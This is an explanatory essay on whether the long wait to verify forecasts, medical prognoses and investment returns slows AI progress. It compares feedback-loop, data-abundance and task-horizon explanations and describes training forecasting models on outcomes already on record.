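# Does late verification slow AI progress? Forecasting, clinical outcomes and investment returns as tests of rival explanations

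## Tasks whose answers can be checked only months or years later

The quality of a forecast, a medical prognosis, a treatment choice or a long-term investment becomes clear only much later. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now attempt all four kinds of work. People disagree about whether the wait itself slows the systems' progress, and the answer affects which abilities are likely to arrive late.

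One question in a 2022 forecasting tournament took almost three years to resolve. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.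 The next set of questions is due to be resolved in 2030.

A prognosis, which predicts what will happen to a patient under usual care, can also take years to check. A doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years must wait the full five years to confirm survival, but will know sooner if the patient dies. A treatment choice is harder to check because it depends on the treatment effect, the difference between the patient's outcome with the treatment and without it. If the doctor prescribes one drug rather than another and the patient is well five years later, the doctor knows how the patient fared on that drug but can never observe how the same patient would have fared without it.

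Investment returns pose a different problem, because interim results arrive regularly but can favor the eventual loser for years. The investor Warren Buffett bet that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, would beat a selection of hedge funds after fees from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017. Protégé Partners, a New York money-management firm, took the other side and picked five funds that held stakes in more than 200 hedge funds. *Warren Buffett loses ground in million dollar bet* (Loomis, 2016) reported that Protégé had put its own chance of winning at about 85%, while Buffett put his at 60%. The two add up to 145%, so at least one side was overconfident. In the first year the index fell 37%, further than any of Protégé's five picks, and *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens* (Loomis, 2011) reported that Protégé was still ahead after three years.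 Buffett won in the end, as the Long Now Foundation announced in *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet*. *Buffett wins 10 year bet with hedge funds* (Investor Daily) put the index fund's average gain over the decade at 8.5% a year, against 0.3% to 6.5% for its rivals.

### Delay and task length

Delay is the time between giving an answer and learning the outcome that shows how good it was. For a forecast, people also call this the horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, however long it then takes to learn the outcome. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "horizon" for task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task duration, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A one-day horizon in this sense does not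 show whether a model can forecast events a day ahead.

The time a task takes and the time until its answer can be checked can vary separately. A one-year forecast may take a skilled person two hours. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) varied the delay while keeping the question the same in *ForecastBench*, a continually updated test of AI forecasting. They asked for the probability that the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on each of eight later dates than on the day the forecasts were due in July 2024. The first date was a week away and the last was in July 2034. Someone with the station's records would spend about the same time on each date. A longer wait also does not always make the question harder. Whether one July day will be warmer than another a week earlier is close to a toss-up, but one of the other dates fell in January,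 when the answer is almost certainly no.

By contrast, some programming tasks take a long time to do but can be checked almost immediately. MirrorCode, a test that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, requires a model to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. Epoch AI estimates in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the hardest would take an unaided engineer weeks to months. To check a finished program, Epoch AI runs it through a set of tests and requires its output to match the original's exactly.

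How long a forecast takes to make depends on how thorough the forecaster wants to be. Karger and colleagues had members of the public answer twenty questions in an hour. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the platform's tournament in early 2026 gave its paid experts three days for each question and the AI systems an hour and a half. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten from the summer of 2026, describes asking an AI system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system drew on 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for fourteen years whether the event happens. Some undertakings, such as running a clinical trial or building up a company, take a long time both to do and to check, which may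 be why the two durations are so often treated as one.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is known, someone has to grade the forecast. For yes-or-no questions, this is usually done with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% about an event that then happens scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who says 95% scores 0.0025. If the event does not happen, they score 0.49 and 0.9025.

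The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

| Stated probability | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
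| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance scores minus infinity if it happens. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes the worst possible score about −6.9. Some published results instead use a Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that on ForecastBench's version, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

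Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 95% has a worse expected score of 0.2725. Every other forecast also does worse on average than 70%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

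On any one question, though, the overconfident forecaster will probably score better, because the event happens seven times in ten and 95% gets the better score each time it does. Smaller differences between forecasters take far longer to detect. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an expected 0.01 per question, but the gap on a single question is either 0.07 in favour of the first or 0.13 in favour of the second. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, after about 340 unrelated questions.

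The results of the 2022 tournament support this. The domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question but less accurate on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Across the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were almost equally accurate.

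A single outcome is equally weak evidence of skill whether it arrives the next morning or years later. Asking more questions need not lengthen the wait, since a researcher who poses 340 one-year questions on the same day has all the answers a year later. Delays add up when each new round of questions has to wait for the results of the last.

Calibration, the first of two further measures, is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Turtel and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bands of probability and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each band, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. In the Metaculus tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no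 questions resolved as yes. A forecaster who had somehow known that figure and answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22 and no ability to tell one question from another.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that missing ability. In medicine, it is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. For example, suppose a model gave risks of 80% and 50% to two patients who died within the year, and 60%, 30% and 10% to three who survived. Of the six possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks five correctly. Its only mistake is ranking the survivor with a 60% risk above the patient who died with a 50% risk. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If every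 risk were halved, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the model's expected number of deaths would drop from 2.3 to 1.15, when two patients actually died. A model can therefore rank patients well even when the risks it gives them are inaccurate.

### How a language model learns from outcomes

Many of the AI forecasters discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word. Each prediction can be checked immediately because the text already contains the next word. Pretraining also teaches the model a lot about how past elections, illnesses and investments turned out.

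A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, and it determines which questions are a fair test. A model whose training text runs to the end of 2025 may recall the Olympiad result instead of forecasting it. Denying it access to later news does not help, because the result is already in the model. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore requires the date of each question to fall after the cutoff of every model in the test. The cutoff can be uncertain, because, as Karger and colleagues point out, people usually estimate it from the dates of the pretraining text, and later stages of training may add newer facts.

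One of those later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the developers adjust the model to make better answers more likely. Turtel and colleagues applied it to forecasting. One of their questions was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before 1 March 2026, and the model could use news only up to 15 January. For each question, the model generated eight answers, each with some reasoning and a final probability. Once the outcome was known, the researchers scored all eight and adjusted the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

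Suppose a model trained on the Brier score gives two answers, 70% and 95%, to a question whose true chance is 70%. Training favours the 95% answer by about 0.04 on the scale of the score when the event happens, and the 70% answer by about 0.21 when it does not. Seven updates in ten therefore push the model towards overconfidence, but over many questions the larger corrections outweigh them and the model moves towards 70%. With only a handful of questions, it could easily end up more overconfident than it began.

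This method cannot start until there is an outcome to score. A set of tests provides one for a program almost at once, but the Olympiad question had none until July 2025. Such delays are the most obvious reason to expect AI to improve slowly at tasks that take months or years to check. They underlie one of the three explanations of uneven progress, that AI advances fastest where feedback is quick. The other two are based on the supply of examples and the length of the task. Delays are a weaker reason to expect slow progress if developers can train on old questions whose outcomes are already recorded, hiding all later information from the model.

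Tasks with long delays also tend to be difficult in other ways. Luck can outweigh skill for years, as it may have in Buffett's bet. Some outcomes are so rare that even a long record contains few of them. The world can change between the cases a model learned from and the one it is now given. And when the answer is an action, such as prescribing a drug, we never see what the alternative would have done. If AI lags on such tasks, any of these difficulties could be the cause, and faster verification would not remove them. To find out whether delay itself slows AI progress, or whether these other difficulties do, we would need cases in which only the delay changes. Such cases are hard to find, since even at Abbeville, moving the date also changes the season.

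## Three explanations of uneven AI progress and what each predicts

Cases in which only the delay changes are hard to find, so the next best approach is to look for tasks on which the rival explanations predict different results. Under the feedback-loop account, AI improves fastest where people or programs can check answers quickly, cheaply and reliably. Under the data-abundance account, progress depends most on how many relevant examples a model can learn from. Under the task-horizon account, AI does worse on tasks that are longer and have more steps that depend on one another.

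All three explanations predict AI's early progress in programming, so that progress can't show which one is right. A computer can check a program in seconds, the internet holds an enormous amount of code, and many useful programming tasks are short.

### The feedback-loop account

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this account its best-known form in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, so anyone who can check the answers to a task can also train a model on it. The model learns most when checks are fast and reliable, because developers can then adjust it many times, each time with a clear signal of which answers were better. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei also thinks the speed of these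 repeated adjustments explains why the digital world has progressed so much faster than the physical one.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. Forecasting the answers to yes-or-no questions has three of them.

| Property | What it requires | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, if the question is precise enough |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | No, while the question is still open |
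| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes: one outcome scores every forecast of it |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks the quality of the solution | No: good forecasts often score worse than bad ones |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Yes: the Brier score ranks any set of probabilities |

Slow feedback and noisy feedback are separate problems. A prediction of an eclipse in 2036 can't be checked for ten years, but luck has almost no effect on the result. A guess about whether a share price will rise in the next second can be checked at once, but the result is almost no evidence of whether the guess was a good one. Because verifier's law includes both speed and low noise among its five properties, a poor record at picking shares would fit the law even if delay did no harm.

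Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, because a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves almost no benchmarks that are slow to verify for comparison.

Changes in the pace of progress are somewhat better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and the researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. They found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, although a computer can score that test too, but they had too little earlier data to be confident of detecting a change. They suggest that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on the test's setup,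 in which models have no external tools. If that is right, quick checking only makes the training possible, and developers still have to decide to do it.

Wei's example of a task that is slow to check is a proposed diet of only bison and broccoli. Someone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. As with a drug, it is also impossible to observe how the same people would have fared without it. Ten years of records on people who chose the diet would not reveal this, because they probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

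The feedback-loop account also leaves some doubt about whether delay still matters once an outcome has been recorded. Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to grade a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. A forecasting question from 2019 now has an answer key too, because the outcome is known. On a strict reading, such records are a poor replacement for fresh outcomes. A long delay then slows learning even where records exist, because each round of training has to wait for new results. On a lenient reading, a recorded outcome is as good as an instant check, and delay matters only where records are missing. The strict reading is the one worth testing, because the lenient one is hard to tell apart from the data-abundance account.

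#### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it provides accurate and reliable feedback and wicked if the feedback is absent or biased. Didau (2015) recounts Hogarth's two examples in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment, because the weather soon shows whether the forecast was right. An emergency-room doctor works in a wicked one, because patients move to other wards or go home. The doctor may never hear what became of them, which is worse than hearing late.

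A later paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it (Brooker takes up the paper in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, 2019). The environment is kind when the two match. By that definition, a model that trains on thousands of old questions is in a kind environment as long as the future resembles the past, no matter how long the original forecasters had to wait for the answers.

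In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposite views of expert intuition, agreed on two requirements for it. The expert's environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Faster feedback helps only with the second requirement, so it would not help anyone learn to predict a fair coin.

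#### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) put the feedback-loop account in economic terms in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of checking the work doesn't fall in the same way, because it depends on people's time and on how long feedback takes to arrive. They observe that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. For tasks with distant consequences, they expect the work to become almost free while checking it remains infeasible.

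This prediction concerns trust more than skill. Buyers might be unable to tell that an AI system's ten-year forecasts are excellent, or competition might push firms to use poor ones. Slow adoption of AI for long-term decisions would therefore not show that AI is bad at them. The early arrival of chat, image and code products is also weak evidence for the feedback-loop account in particular, because the internet supplies large amounts of all three kinds of data.

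#### Research taste

Choosing which research to pursue seems especially hard for AI. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter, and the real test is how other people respond to it over the following years. Some people conclude that no automatic grader could teach a model research taste.

One reply is that a task can look impossible to check because every attempt at it is still hopeless. Suppose a researcher grades models' attempts to repeat a known experiment against a list of requirements. While the models meet none of them, every attempt scores zero, which leaves nothing to train on. Once the models meet a few, the number of requirements met becomes a usable score. Anyone who checks only whether the whole experiment worked will see years of failure and then a sudden success. The reply is less convincing for new research, because nobody can write the list without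 already knowing what a good result looks like.

METR's latest tests, reported in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The coverage attributes such weaknesses to success being "ill-defined or slow to confirm", which are two different obstacles. METR's staff could judge the designs without waiting years, so the models' weakness there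 has more to do with the lack of an agreed standard than with delay.

### The data-abundance account

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which data determine what AI can do well. Data are specific to a task, so training a model to build financial forecasts takes different data from training a surgical robot, though some data also help with related tasks. Firms automate a task when machines cost less than workers, and doing the task then produces more data.

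The loop favours tasks that start with plenty of data. In one version of the model, a closely linked "core" of data-rich industries automates quickly because each one's data help the others. The "periphery" receives little of this spillover and automates later. In the long run, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share were inversely proportional to time, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, and again by year 40. Farboodi and colleagues derive these results from assumptions and do not measure them. In their model, "automated" means done more cheaply than by a person, not necessarily more accurately.

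The model has no separate delay between doing a task and learning how it turned out, but one is easy to add. Suppose a hospital has kept records of 1,000 patients a year for 30 years. It knows what happened within a month to almost all 30,000 of them, and within five years to about 25,000. Waiting for five-year results therefore leaves out a sixth of the patients, and the number left out stays at about 5,000 as the records grow. But a drug that has been available for only four years has no five-year results. The data-abundance account therefore predicts that a long delay does a lot of harm where records are short and very little where they are long.

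A longer wait for results can reduce the number of independent examples in the same amount of data, and this affects investment returns far more than patient outcomes. One patient's survival has little bearing on another's, but two ten-year returns that begin a month apart cover almost the same decade. Thirty years of share prices contain about 7,500 trading days but only three ten-year periods that do not overlap.

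### The task-horizon account

The usual explanation for why long tasks are hard is that errors accumulate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that AI systems struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake on any step. It completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. Halving its error rate to 0.5% a step would double the length of task it can complete half the time, to 138 steps.

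METR measures task length by paying skilled people to attempt its tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. By May 2026 models had become so capable that METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

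Length only partly explains why these tasks are hard. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If small independent errors were the only cause of failure, it should have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks.

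Outside software, task length seems to matter much less. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models more than 6,000 kinds of task drawn from a United States government list of the tasks in each occupation. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings of whether a manager would accept an answer without edits, and on average 60% of answers passed. Around that average, a task ten times as long had a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower. In roughly half of the job families, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of length from zero.

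The two sets of results may differ because the tasks do. One mistake often makes a program fail completely, while a report with a weak paragraph may still be acceptable. Mertens and colleagues also used an AI model to select tasks on which AI seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%, which may have removed some of the hardest tasks. Their raters judged the work straight away, so they could approve a market analysis that turns out to be wrong two years later. The flat curve is therefore not evidence that AI does well on tasks with late outcomes.

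Longer tasks can delay training, because a model usually has to finish a task before anyone can grade it. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke considers the argument that progress should therefore have slowed as tasks got longer. No slowdown was obvious, and Goedecke suggests that developers may have more than made up for the delay by fixing mistakes in their training software or by making models more persistent. Goedecke also doubts that anyone can measure the pace of progress well enough to be sure. Developers can shorten the time a computer takes to finish a task, or spend money to offset it, but they can do neither with the five years before a patient's outcome is known.

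The task-horizon account predicts the same performance on a question about next week as on one about next year if both take equally long to research, because a later date does not make the task longer. Counting the additional events that happen before the later date as part of the task would stretch the account, since the forecaster does not have to carry them out.

### Where the predictions differ

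The table uses the strict version of the feedback-loop account, and each prediction assumes that everything else about the tasks is equal.

| Comparison | Feedback-loop account | Data-abundance account | Task-horizon account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts one week and one year ahead | Faster progress on one-week forecasts | Little difference if both have many past examples | No difference if both take equally long to make |
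| Forecasts one year and ten years ahead | Faster progress on one-year forecasts | Faster progress on one-year forecasts, which have more separate examples | No difference if both take equally long to make |
| Common and rare diseases with equally late outcomes | No difference | Faster progress on common diseases | No difference if the cases take equally long to assess |
| Prognosis for 30 days and for five years | Faster progress on 30-day prognosis | Little difference if records go back far enough | No difference |
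| Choosing treatments with early and late effects | Faster progress where effects appear early | Depends on how many informative comparisons between treatments exist | A single prescription is easier than managing months of care |
| Predicting returns over a day and over ten years | Faster progress on daily returns | Faster progress on daily returns, which have far more separate examples | No difference for a single prediction; running a fund for ten years is harder |

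The feedback-loop and data-abundance accounts make the same prediction about ten-year forecasts and ten-year returns, so poor results there would not show which one is right. Running a company or a clinical trial is an even less informative test. Both are long jobs with few past examples and late results, so all three accounts predict that they will be hard for AI. A rare disease with a five-year outcome is also a weak test of delay, because the data-abundance account alone predicts slow progress.

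Five-year survival in a common cancer is a much better test. Many patients are on record and assessing each one need not take long, but every new outcome takes up to five years, so only the feedback-loop account predicts slow progress. A rare disease that a laboratory test can confirm within days is the opposite case, with quick feedback but few examples. Long programming jobs with automatic checks distinguish the task-horizon account from the feedback-loop account, and METR's rising measurements suggest that length alone is not a lasting barrier when checking is quick.

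None of the accounts deals fully with luck. Daily share returns arrive quickly and in great numbers, so both the feedback-loop and data-abundance accounts predict that AI will do better at them than at ten-year returns. But daily returns are also extremely noisy, and AI could do badly at them for that reason alone. In treatment choice, records don't show how a patient would have fared under the treatment not given, and more ordinary patient records would not necessarily make up for that.

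### Three meanings of "slowed"

People who say that delay slows AI down may mean that AI is currently worse than skilled humans at tasks with late outcomes, that it is improving more slowly at those tasks than at others, or that it will eventually stop improving at a lower level. One of these can be true without the others. METR found similar exponential trends across several kinds of work, but with very different time horizons, so AI can be well behind in one field and still be improving there at a similar rate.

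Human forecasters learn under the same delay as AI, so comparing the two may not show whether delay has slowed AI. Someone who makes one-year forecasts for forty years gets only forty rounds of results. Late feedback could leave people and AI equally accurate, but both far less accurate than faster feedback would have made them. In chess, where a game gives its result within hours, programs far surpassed the best players long ago. Delay could therefore have slowed an AI system even if it matches the best human forecasters. A gap between AI and humans that widened with the delay would be more informative, but it would show only that longer delays are associated with a greater loss of accuracy for AI than for people.

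The measured rate of AI progress depends heavily on the measure used. Mertens and colleagues describe the same progress in three ways: success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The last figure sounds by far the fastest, largely because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task lowers success by only about two percentage points, so a small gain in accuracy is equivalent to a large gain in length.

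Even equal steps on one scale may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly became more difficult for AI as their length increased from two minutes to 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Without such units, it is hard to say whether a gain on one-week forecasts is larger than a gain on five-year prognoses.

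The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their levels. In January 2026, METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that relatively few of its tasks were still beyond the newest models. It later reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks matters even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as the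 figure for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

Chance also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Suppose the best possible forecaster could give probabilities of 90% or 10% on every one-week question, but only 70% or 30% on every one-year question. The lowest Brier scores anyone could expect would be 0.09 on the one-week questions and 0.21 on the one-year questions. An AI system that started by answering 50% to everything would score 0.25 on both. If it then improved to 0.21 on both, it would have made all the improvement possible on the one-year questions but only a quarter of the improvement possible on the one-week questions. After that, only its one-week score could improve further, and the cause would be the unpredictability of the one-year events rather than late feedback.

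## Training models on outcomes that arrive late

On the strict reading of the feedback-loop account, a long delay slows learning because each round of training has to wait for new results. The main reply is that the waiting can happen before training begins. In a method called replay, developers score a model's new answers against outcomes already on record. For example, after a parliament votes on whether to confirm a new prime minister, developers can use the result to score any number of forecasts, including those from models that did not exist at the time, as long as the models see only what people knew before the vote. Replay works only if the answer has no effect on the outcome, which is true of this vote but not of many treatment decisions.

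A language model can be trained to forecast using past events, as long as they happened after its knowledge cutoff. If its training text ends a year ago, the text doesn't include the result of last month's election, so the model has to predict it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used past events in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because waiting for new ones to resolve would have made training too slow.

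### Replay step by step

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model by replay. This experiment came before the one with the tariff question. The researchers chose a date in an archive of English-language news and, using only articles from before that date, generated a yes-or-no question about something that would be settled afterwards.

They then gave the predictor, the model being trained, only the articles from before the freeze. A separate model, the resolver, stayed fixed throughout and used later articles to determine whether the event had happened. The resolver never received the forecasts, so the predictor could not improve its score by influencing the resolver's answer. The researchers discarded any question the resolver could not settle with high confidence, and every remaining question had its outcome before training began.

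The predictor was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. As in the tariff experiment, training favoured answers that scored above their group's average. The predictor gave four answers to each question, and the researchers calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean log score from the answer's own. Advantages further from zero, in either direction, led to larger changes in the parameters.

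Suppose the four answers to a question are 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −0.223, −0.511, −0.693 and −1.204, with a mean of −0.658. The advantage of the 80% answer is −0.223 + 0.658 = 0.435. If the event does not happen, the mean is −0.894. The table shows both cases and the average over them if the true chance is 60%.

| Answer | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average if the true chance is 60% |
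|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.435 | −0.716 | −0.025 |
| 60% | +0.147 | −0.022 | +0.079 |
| 50% | −0.035 | +0.201 | +0.059 |
| 30% | −0.546 | +0.537 | −0.113 |

As with the Brier score, the best answer scores highest only on average. Subtracting the mean score removes some of the luck, because all four answers are scored against the same outcome and the model learns only from the differences between their scores.

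Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. One pass through the questions took 160 updates of 32 questions each. They then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

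The untrained model's score was poor, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Part of the improvement was in calibration, with the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 0.218 to 0.104. Smoothing out random variation between answers does not fully explain the improvement, because taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its score only to 0.239.

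The questions took between a few days and several weeks to resolve. If the typical wait had been two weeks and each of the 160 updates had needed results from the latest version of the model, training would have taken more than six years. Because the outcomes were already on record, training involved no waiting. This is strong evidence against the strict reading for short delays. It does not show that old outcomes are as good as new ones, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on new ones.

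Training on outcomes also improved another model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 forecasting questions with known outcomes. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models in the comparison.

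### How many past questions there are

If models can be trained on past outcomes, the number of usable questions limits training. Earlier researchers took most of their questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. People have to write those questions by hand, so the markets had fewer than Chandak and colleagues wanted. They also wanted fewer yes-or-no questions, because a model that reasons badly can still guess many of them correctly.

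A language model wrote three questions about each of some 248,000 news articles. One such question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model discarded questions that were ambiguous or that the article did not answer, and rewrote those that gave the answer away. This left 52,000 of about 745,000 questions.

More than 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks still contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the giveaways.

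The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, was competitive with much larger models on questions from May to August 2025. In a separate test with another model, accuracy and Brier-style scores kept improving as the researchers added questions, which is what the data-abundance account predicts. They also found no notable difference between training on the questions in the order the events were resolved and in random order. The order should have mattered if a model had to follow events as they unfolded to learn from them, although these questions covered only about 16 months.

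Developers can score any number of answers against one outcome, but reusing that outcome adds no new information about the world. A model trained on the same questions enough times can memorise how each one turned out. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which suggests that the forecasts no longer reflect the strength of the evidence.

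Replay is also less useful for very long delays. To practise fairly, the model should know nothing from after the forecast date, so the longest delay it can practise on is roughly the time since its knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff 18 months ago can practise one-year forecasts but not five-year ones. Developers could train an older model instead, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, they would lose the improvements of newer models. A program that learns only from hospital records avoids this problem because its developers choose exactly which years of records to train it on.

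### Learning from live forecasts

The alternative to replay is to forecast events that are still open and wait for the outcomes. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. At eight in the evening, it collects questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a particular two-degree range. The model searches the web at least once and gives a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt, including the searches. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, gives each stored attempt a reward based on the Brier score and uses the attempts to update the model.

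Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days, with 500 questions a day and four attempts at each. They saved a version of each model every day and tested all the versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days, so late feedback can train a model, at least when it is only a day late. They did not train the same models on an equal number of old questions, so the result does not show whether live outcomes work better than recorded ones.

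Over five days of observation, the system could not find outcomes for an average of 36% of next-day questions at the scheduled time. Some websites had not yet published the result, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. The system discarded those questions instead of checking again later. At that rate, 500 questions a day would leave about 320 usable ones, or some 2,600 over eight days, about half as many as Turtel and colleagues used.

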